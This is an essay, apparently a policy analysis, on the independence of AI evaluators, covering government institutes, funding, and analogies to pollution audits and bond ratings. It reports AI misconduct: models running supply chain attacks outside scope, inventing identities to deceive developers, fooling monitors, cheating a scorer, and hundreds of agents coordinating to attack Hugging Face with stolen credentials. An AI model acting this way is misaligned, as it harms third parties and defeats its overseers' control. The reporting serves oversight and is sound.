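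UK AISI worked with OpenAI from May to August 2025 on the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave it helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and the company's internal policy on biological misuse. UK AISI could also read the chain of thought of the models that monitor users' conversations, and have individual protections switched off to test the others separately. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

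Access on this scale goes well beyond the ten days of queries that METR had with Opus 5.5. OpenAI concluded that a continuing collaboration can achieve more than a single evaluation before a release. Developers also benefit from giving this kind of access, because the institute helps them fix the product.

The institutes left it mostly to the companies to describe the work publicly. The UK's AI Security Institute referred readers to posts on OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites, and NIST did the same for CAISI's work. OpenAI's post only outlines the attacks, which is sensible because details could help attackers. But it doesn't list the dozen or more reports from UK AISI or say that the company fixed every problem in them. It includes UK AISI's opinion that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

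The flaws were presumably unwelcome, but an account of quick repairs is good publicity, so these cases are weak evidence that the institutes can publish something a developer would rather keep quiet. They are also the closest recorded examples of a jointly edited report, because the tested company wrote and published the text that included a government body's findings. Whether either institute had a say in the wording is not public.

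### Findings that UK AISI published

In 2026 UK AISI published several results of its own. In April it tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, in a simulated attack on what it called a "small, weakly defended network". Transformer found that Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered, but none from CAISI. A strong result in a hacking test is only partly bad for a developer, because it also advertises the model's ability.

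Evidence of misbehaviour has no such benefit. In August, UK AISI reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, about 8%. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) mentions that an Anthropic model took on multiple fake identities.

The following month UK AISI published an even less flattering report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release. It ran a security exercise inside a simulated internet to see whether the model would attack targets outside the exercise. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking, were switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply chain attack (planting harmful code in software that other people install) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra also invented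 identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. The model still occasionally carried out a complete attack on outside targets. It often requested permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

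UK AISI named the test's main weakness, which is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. It wrote only that the model could "possibl[y]" attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. It also acknowledged that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks. These qualifications are fair to OpenAI, and a reader can still easily see that the newest model did worst.

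OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, but UK AISI's findings were not reported until the end of the month, so the first customers chose the model without them. The gap may be due to the time it takes to analyse and write up the runs, or to an understanding with OpenAI about when to publish. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI asked for a delay. UK AISI may also have told the company its findings privately before the release, as it did with the safeguards in 2025.

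The most recent report, from December 1, covers Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. UK AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

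UK AISI published a long list of reasons for caution about its results. It had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. It also disclosed that it had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines and gave them a better start than intended. But the institute also wrote that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared".

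OpenAI had put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale two weeks before this report. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports the company's reply that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking. UK AISI had said the same about the safeguards, so they hardly disagreed.

This is a better record of candour than the 2025 posts, but it covers only one institute over a few months. The terms on which developers may comment on UK AISI's drafts are not public. If a developer asked the institute to drop a finding and the institute agreed, outsiders would have no way of knowing.

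### Political control in the United States

CAISI had more trouble with the White House than with the developers. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over as director. Transformer reports that the move was attributed in part to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the new executive order. CAISI continued testing, but the government kept the results from the public. In July Burns's successor resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

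The pause had not ended by November. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story, reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. Two former officials told the AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October it did issue ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing, together with two security agencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, but these are general guidance and don't show the public how any particular model performed.

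Developers did not ask for this, as far as anyone has reported. OpenAI called for CAISI to have more money and more responsibilities and, according to the June article, pressed officials to preserve the unit's power. OpenAI may value competent testing, and the fixes to ChatGPT Agent are some evidence that it does. It may also prefer dealing with a small civilian unit that cannot block a release to dealing with security officials who might block one. Analysts quoted in the June article expected companies to worry about that.

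Governments also have their own reasons to go easy on domestic companies. NIST describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, and NIST's parent department exists to promote economic growth. David Sacks, an investor who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation. Some critics of the new reporting line fear that officials could alter or mute findings in deference to the industry, though nobody has produced an example of an altered finding. Others think that working closer to the president could make CAISI more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

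British ministers also have an interest in good news. When UK AISI published its first report on trends in AI in December 2025, the government praised "huge strides" in safeguards. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, cites a 40-fold increase in the time testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules, from minutes to several hours. It also acknowledges that every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way.

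### What public money buys

A government can provide some things that private evaluators struggle to get. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the design of Zero Energy. CAISI can bring in specialists from across the government and test in classified settings, which matters for weapons questions that an outside group could not lawfully study in full. Both institutes have attracted strong researchers. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, is CAISI's head of AI safety.

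Classified results, however, stay secret. According to the June article, CAISI, as a civilian agency, used to share its findings with the public and other researchers, but analysts doubt this will continue if security agencies take more control. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. Like a private evaluator, a government evaluator may need a company's permission to publish, and it may also need permission from its own government.

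The amount of public money also matters. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a two-year loan, and reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. This gap may help explain why developers credit UK AISI with so many discoveries in their system cards. UK AISI's influence probably helps too. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute sent the prime minister its Zero Energy findings before publishing them.

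That closeness could become a weakness. There are no published reports of political interference at UK AISI, but the same was true of the US institute before 2026. A prime minister who wanted fewer warnings about British or American models might have similar means of discouraging them. Transformer suggests that writing CAISI's role into law would help protect it from political influence. Public funding has protected both institutes from the threat of losing a client, but it has not given them a right to access models, and it did not protect CAISI's right to report on them.

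### Scale AI and Meta

An institute with little money may hire or partner with a private company, which can bring back the conflicts of interest that public funding was meant to avoid. In February 2025 the US institute partnered with Scale AI, a company that builds data and tests for AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the arrangement as a cooperative research and development agreement, under which a government body and a company do research together. People often describe it less exactly, as the institute's choice of its first independent evaluator, but it did not give Scale any authority over developers.

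The institute and Scale AI planned to design tests jointly. Developers of any size could then have Scale run the tests and, according to Scale, "choose whether to share the results" with the institute. Scale argued that the arrangement would spare governments the cost of building their own testing facilities. It would also have let developers withhold poor results from the government.

Four months later the AI developer Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. A developer now owned almost half of a company that was writing tests with the government. Meta could gain if it learned the questions in advance, or if Scale chose topics on which Meta's models do well. Other developers might also hesitate to let Scale test their unreleased models.

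The partnership continued, and in October 2026 it produced its first test, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful ends. Scale tried it on roughly 30 advanced models. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject, which reduces the worry about Scale picking convenient topics. He also stressed that the questions had to be new to every model.

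FedScoop's account does not mention Meta's stake in Scale or any barrier between Meta and the Scale staff who hold the test questions. There is no evidence that Meta has seen the questions. But CAISI had by then stopped publishing its own assessments, so Scale, which Meta partly owned, was releasing results from a test it had built with the government while the government's own results stayed private. CAISI could lower the risk by keeping the questions itself and running the models on its own systems. NIST has begun a separate programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen.

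## Who pays the evaluators, and does it matter who pays?

Developers run most of the tests in their own system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% are internal. Outside organisations ran the other 166 or so, about two per system card. The same outside evaluators recur in several developers' cards, and some take money from developers they help to evaluate.

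A small group of foundations, companies and governments funds outside AI safety evaluation. The paper finds that this funding is significantly more concentrated than it would be if it were allocated at random. This is a weak test, since few foundations take an interest in AI testing and nobody would expect them to choose grantees at random. The concentration still matters because two evaluators that seem to confirm each other's results may have the same funder, and if a large funder loses interest, several evaluators could run short of money at once.

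The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. METR sorts information, including information about its funding and its relationships with developers, into six levels of confidentiality, and only the lowest level is public (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). A count of evaluations also gives a long investigation the same weight as a quick one, so the 68% does not measure how much of the useful evidence comes from developers.

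Developers also decide which tests to cite. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 of the developers' own release reports and 248 outside sources. It found the developers' reporting on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental costs sparse and often superficial. A reader who relied on system cards alone would probably miss much of what outsiders had found on those subjects.

### Donations, fees and free computing

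METR gets most of its money from donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. UK AISI also funds it, and METR earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is about seven times CAISI's annual budget as reported by the Associated Press, though METR may receive the money over several years.

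METR has tightened its rules on donors. In an earlier fundraising appeal, it was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, provided that the donors were not senior decision-makers and that such donations made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses all donations from developers' employees.

METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free tokens, the units of text that developers use to measure model usage. Several developers have also given METR continuing access for research when it had no evaluation under way. METR calls the free tokens "significant" but gives no dollar value, so outsiders cannot compare them with the donations.

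An evaluator that refuses developers' money may come to depend heavily on one donor instead. Epoch AI's *Support us* shows how large one donor's contribution can be. In 2026 the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving gave the non-profit, which tracks AI progress and writes benchmarks, $22.7 million in general support, $2.7 million for a public tracker of data centres and $600,000 for computing. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient for the field as a whole, and argues for a common fund that developers would pay into.

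AVERI takes no cash from frontier companies but accepts credits for using their models. It does no audits, so a developer could not punish it by choosing a different auditor.

Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair compensation, and it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate. To try to limit the resulting conflict of interest, it refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome. It also refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, outside the contracts for that work. Apollo does not publish its income, or the share that comes from developers, alongside these rules, so readers cannot judge how much it would lose if a developer left.

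Evaluators can reasonably charge developers for testing. Developers create the need for it, and if they pay, the field can grow as they release more models, without waiting for a foundation to approve a grant. A fixed fee also removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, because the evaluator earns the same whatever it finds. But the evaluator still hopes for the next contract, and the developer can choose someone else without explaining why.

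Commercial firms such as Irregular and Vals AI, which ranks models on professional tasks, need customers to survive. They can reduce their dependence on any one developer by selling to many customers, including companies that buy AI models and want to know which ones work. But there are very few possible customers for tests of unreleased models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that outside evaluations typically happen when a developer opts in, or commissions and pays for them, as in Anthropic's partnership with the consultancy Accenture.

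### Ties that payment rules miss

Some donors to evaluators have also invested in developers, a connection that a ban on money from AI companies does not cover. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part in it. Tallinn is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, both of which METR lists among its supporters. Moskovitz is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving. If the three men have kept their stakes, a damaging report on Anthropic could cost them money, yet their philanthropies help fund the evaluators who write such reports. There is no public evidence that any of them has tried to influence a finding, and all three also fund work on the dangers of AI.

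Staff can also have a financial stake in a developer, perhaps shares from an earlier job. Apollo recuses anyone with such a stake from evaluating that developer. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the AI Evaluator Forum has proposed minimum conditions that also cover recusal and pay that depends on results.

The hope of a future job is harder to deal with, because nobody can declare it as an asset. METR hires people who might otherwise work at developers, and has said that developers' pay offers constrain its recruiting. People also move from developers to evaluation work, as Brundage and Christiano did after leaving OpenAI. Evaluators need such people, because someone who has helped build these models knows better where to look for problems. But a researcher who expects to apply to Anthropic next year has a personal reason to stay on good terms with the company.

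Donors can also push an evaluator towards alarm. A foundation that worries about catastrophe may be more willing to renew a grant when the evaluator keeps finding danger. *Key Institutional Considerations* warns of both pressures, which it calls "industry and ideological capture".

### When softening a report would pay

Suppose an evaluator has found something that the developer would prefer not to see in print. The evaluator can report it plainly or soften the wording. Let *p* be the added chance that a candid report costs the evaluator the engagement, and *V* the value of that engagement. Let *d* be the chance that someone discovers the softening, and *R* the loss that would follow. For an evaluator that cares only about money, softening pays when

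*p* × *V* > *d* × *R*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a candid report raises an evaluator's chance of losing a $2 million engagement by 0.3. The expected cost of candour is then $600,000 (0.3 × $2 million). If softening the report has a 0.1 chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the evaluator $4 million in lost work and donations, the expected cost of softening is $400,000 (0.1 × $4 million), which is $200,000 less than that of candour.

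Each of the usual remedies changes one of the four terms. The last column of the table shows how much each term would have to change, with the others held constant, to make softening unprofitable.

| Remedy | Effect | Softening stops paying when |
|---|---|---|
| An outside body assigns the evaluator | Lowers *p* | *p* is below 0.2 |
| A donor or central fund pays the fee, so the developer cannot withdraw it | Lowers *V* | *V* is below about $1.33 million |
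| A second team repeats some of the tests | Raises *d* | *d* is above 0.15 |
| An evaluator caught softening loses its accreditation | Raises *R* | *R* is above $6 million |

Nobody has measured these quantities for AI evaluators, and *p* surely varies with the finding. A developer may be glad to hear about a flaw it can fix in a day, as OpenAI apparently was when CAISI broke into ChatGPT Agent. *p* could then be zero or even negative, because candour makes the evaluator more useful. It is probably higher for a finding that would delay a release by two months. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists losing access and legal threats among the risks for researchers who probe models, so *p* is probably above zero for at least some unwelcome work.

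The inequality also assumes that evaluators weigh the gain from softening a report against the risk of punishment. Most people who go into this work care about getting the answer right and would refuse to soften a report even if it paid, but they could still soften one without noticing. Psychologists who studied accountants have suggested that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, the threat of punishment would do little, because the auditors would not think they had done anything wrong. A second team with no ties to the client would still help, since it could catch honest mistakes as well as deliberate distortions.

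### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest experimental evidence that such remedies work comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required certain plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chose the auditor and paid it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the state's pollution regulator approved the changes and had its own people on the study team. (3ie, an organisation that funds impact evaluations, helped to pay for the trial.)

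The old system had strict rules on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and could lose the certificate for filing false reports. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while the researchers estimated that an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At the prices plants paid, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

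The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under the new arrangement and left 240 under the old one. The new arrangement had four parts, which correspond closely to the terms of the inequality:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it. A plant could no longer shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one, which lowered *p*.
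- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. The plant therefore had no control over the fee, which is part of *V*.
- Staff from engineering colleges went back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds, so *d* was much higher than before.
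- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. This raised *R*, the cost of being caught.

Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old arrangement, so the researchers could see how honest the ordinary audits were. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

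The new arrangement cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 5%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants that could not choose it, so better auditors do not explain the change. There was also some evidence that firms that had recently been through a back-check reported more accurately at plants under the old arrangement, perhaps because they had begun to expect checks there too.

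Average emissions also fell, and about six months after the last audits they were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. All of it came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator rarely took severe action against a plant slightly above the limit but threatened closure or cut off the utilities in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The average effect also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine.

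Because the researchers introduced the reforms together, they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this part had its own effect. But the researchers did not randomise that change. They also argue that the parts support each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee without any checks can keep the money and still please the plant. An auditor who is checked but not paid differently still has a reason to seem lenient, since the plant decides whether to hire it again.

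The researchers put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and tentatively valued the benefits at $7,300. They warn that two years is a short time and that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors they were checking.

### Bond ratings before and after 1974

The history of bond ratings suggests that changing who pays can alter a judgement even if nothing else about the arrangement changes. A rating agency grades the risk that a borrower will fail to repay. Investors used to pay for the grades, but Moody's began charging issuers, the companies whose bonds it rated, in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For about four years, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors.

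*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. An improvement in the economy cannot easily explain the rise, because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout.

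Jiang and colleagues put the average rating increase at about 20% of a category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. This lowered the issuer's interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, which saved it $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees and for weaker bonds whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade, which were the cases where S&P had most reason to please the issuer. If S&P had simply relaxed its standards, the other bonds' ratings should have risen too.

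None of this shows that the higher ratings were wrong. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same period and reached a different conclusion. He found that the more optimistic ratings from agencies that charged issuers predicted higher profits later, and that these agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults and predicted them earlier. His explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency more private information about the company.

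The two studies can both be right. Jiang and colleagues show that ratings rose where agencies stood to earn more, and Bonsall shows that ratings became more informative overall. An agency could have learned more from its clients and also given the most valuable ones the benefit of the doubt. AI evaluators face much the same trade-off. METR learned of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to hide misalignment because OpenAI chose to tell it, and an evaluator on bad terms with OpenAI might never have heard about them.

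*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) finds that credit ratings are also likely to be biased when investors pay for them, because of the investors' own preferences. The bias is smaller when the rated company has more sophisticated investors, who scrutinise the rating. For AI evaluators that depend on donations, the equivalent would be expert readers willing to criticise a report that exaggerates a danger.

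Separating roles inside the organisation may also help. Duflo and colleagues mention research by Griffin and Tang on a single rating agency that graded packages of debt. The team that monitored the ratings judged the debt more accurately than the team that was more focused on business. An AI evaluator could separate the staff who negotiate access from those who write the conclusions, if it has enough staff.

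### Where AI evaluation differs

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all certified to take the same measurements, so it made little difference which firm went to which plant. AI evaluation has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and they specialise. A random draw for a test of biological knowledge would have to exclude Irregular, and might include only SecureBio and one or two others. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for work of that kind, but the longer contact might also make evaluators more sympathetic to the developer.

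An evaluator of the most advanced models has only a handful of possible clients, whereas an auditor in Gujarat that upset one plant had hundreds of others to work for. Losing OpenAI or Anthropic could remove a large part of the evaluator's work, so *V* is very large. But a scandal would also do METR far more damage, because journalists and rival researchers read every report it publishes closely, while few people outside the regulator would ever have looked at an audit of a textile factory in Surat. That makes *R* large as well. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in concentrated markets, but they add that even very concentrated markets in the United States did not keep reporting reliable without a regulator watching.

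The most serious difference is probably that AI evaluation has no agreed pass mark. The legal limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second team could measure the same chimney and compare readings. METR, by contrast, got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated the model's cheating, and it published all three. A less scrupulous evaluator could have published only the figure that suited its client and defended the choice on technical grounds, and a reviewer would have had trouble proving that it had softened the result. In the inequality, *d* is low because nobody can say exactly what an honest report would have contained.

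Having a second team repeat the test would help, but the team would need the same checkpoint with the same safeguards switched off, and only the developer can supply those. The developer might also replace the model before the team got permission. It would be easier for the second team to review the transcripts of the original runs, which would catch a misleading summary but not a badly designed test.

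More honest reports may have less effect in AI than they did in Gujarat, where the dirtiest plants cut their pollution because the regulator could shut them down. If nobody will delay or restrict a model because of what an evaluator finds, a more honest report might not change the developer's behaviour, though it would still inform customers and researchers.

Access is the hardest part to copy, because it may be worth more to an evaluator than any fee. Donors support METR partly because it gets to see models that others do not, and it would find it harder to raise the next $71 million without that access. Suppose that of the $2 million at stake in the invented example, $500,000 is the fee and $1.5 million is the value of access, including the donations and future work that depend on it. An evaluator that refuses the fee still stands to lose 0.3 × $1.5 million, or $450,000, by being candid,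 against $400,000 for softening. Softening therefore still leaves it better off, even though it has given up a quarter of the engagement's value. A central fund that paid the fee would not change this as long as the developer still chose whom to admit.

In Gujarat, random assignment dealt with this problem because auditors did not need a plant's goodwill to get inside. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, whereas a developer faces no comparable penalty for turning METR away.

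## Does dependence change what evaluators publish?

METR acknowledged in two 2026 reports that its wish to stay on good terms with developers had affected what it published. It takes no fees for such work, but it needs access. It was also not short of money. It received $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024, according to CNBC (2026), and in August 2026 it announced commitments of more than five times that amount.

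### The Frontier Risk Report

In February and March 2026, METR studied whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR read the raw chain of thought of its most capable internal model and told METR how it used and monitored its agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote one public report covering all four.

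METR published unflattering findings about the companies' agents and monitoring. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that on hard tasks agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions, and that some of the companies' monitoring could be switched off or fooled.

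The companies had no right to veto the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits after they commented. But a month later, OpenAI still required approval for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The companies could influence the report in other ways. Each could withdraw silently until it approved the release of its information, and could redact or anonymise anything non-public about itself. METR told readers about a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called this judgement subjective. It disclosed that a number of interesting details supporting its main claims had been removed without a note in the text. Readers therefore cannot tell how many details are missing or which company wanted them removed.

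METR also held back voluntarily. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases it left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR wrote that it still stands by its claims and conclusions.

Any careful author drops weak claims about side issues, but METR does not say whether it would have dropped an equally weak claim that flattered a company. If it held unflattering claims to a higher standard, the report would favour the companies even though every sentence in it was true. The missing comparisons are probably a bigger loss. A customer or a regulator would want to know which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring, and the company in last place would have had a reason to improve. But a company that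 expected to come last might not have taken part.

### What a silent exit hides

Suppose 100 companies agree to be tested, and a fifth of them have a serious fault. The tests find 70% of these faults and never raise a false alarm. Half of the companies whose faults are found then withdraw, and nobody outside learns that they took part. The table shows the results using these invented numbers.

| | With silent exit | Without exit |
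|---|---|---|
| Sound companies | 80 | 80 |
| Faulty, but the tests miss it | 6 | 6 |
| Faulty, found out, withdrew unseen | 7 | 0 |
| All companies with no published adverse finding | 93 | 86 |
| Share of these that are faulty | 13 / 93, about 14% | 6 / 86, about 7% |

Before any testing, the chance that a given company had a serious fault was 20%. If there is no adverse finding, that chance falls to 7% when companies cannot leave, but only to 14% when they can leave silently.

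The extra risk comes only from companies that the evaluator has published nothing about. A company named in a published report evidently stayed to the end, and if the report finds no fault, the chance that the company has one is 7% under either rule. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed in METR's exercise, but the public cannot know whether a fifth company joined and left. The example also does not account for a company that stays but threatens to leave to get milder wording.

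The best argument for a silent exit is that companies might refuse to take part without one. Suppose a ban on silent exits kept away half of the 100 companies, including half of the faulty ones. The evaluator would then test ten faulty companies and expose seven, the same number as before. There would again be 93 companies with no adverse finding, 13 of them faulty. With these numbers, the public learns more under a ban only if over half the companies still take part. The companies would learn less, because the evaluator would find seven faults instead of 14. A company that knows about a fault can repair it even if it then withdraws.

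METR could publish the number of withdrawals without naming the developers, but there are so few frontier developers that readers would probably guess which ones had withdrawn.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills on a set of tasks called ExploitGym, some of which were accidentally impossible to complete. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that the agents could cheat it.

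OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes the terms. The original plan was two days on OpenAI's premises at the end of July. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in the middle of the month. They received a much fuller set only on the last visit, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

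The extra days changed what the investigators found. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", a name that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage of some project. It was an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. Cotra said the team understood the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on its last day at OpenAI, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times article in The Indian Express. A report written after the two planned days would have missed this, and readers could not have known. OpenAI deserves credit for asking the team back, but six days is still far less than the weeks or months that METR had said a full investigation could take, as The Decoder reported.

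Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators warned that such summaries might make the agents look better, more impressive or better coordinated than they were. They also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them.

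A short access period can soften a report even if nobody asks for softer wording. With more time, the investigators could have read more of the transcripts themselves. They used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI in six days, one of the few dollar figures METR has given for such support.

OpenAI also set the scope. The dates it chose, June 26 to July 13, excluded the agents' use of similar message boards since May and their later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The team agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood, told the Times that the investigation covered only a small part of events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the break-in at OpenAI was probably better evidence of how severe the incident was.

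OpenAI added one of the seven questions in scope, which asked whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair, because the designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and the investigators found that impossible tasks drive agents to look for ways to cheat. The answer also shifts some attention from OpenAI's models to someone else's test.

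OpenAI could then redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some background on how it had trained and used the main model in the attack. In response to OpenAI's comments, the investigators made corrections and edited the text for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They say that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

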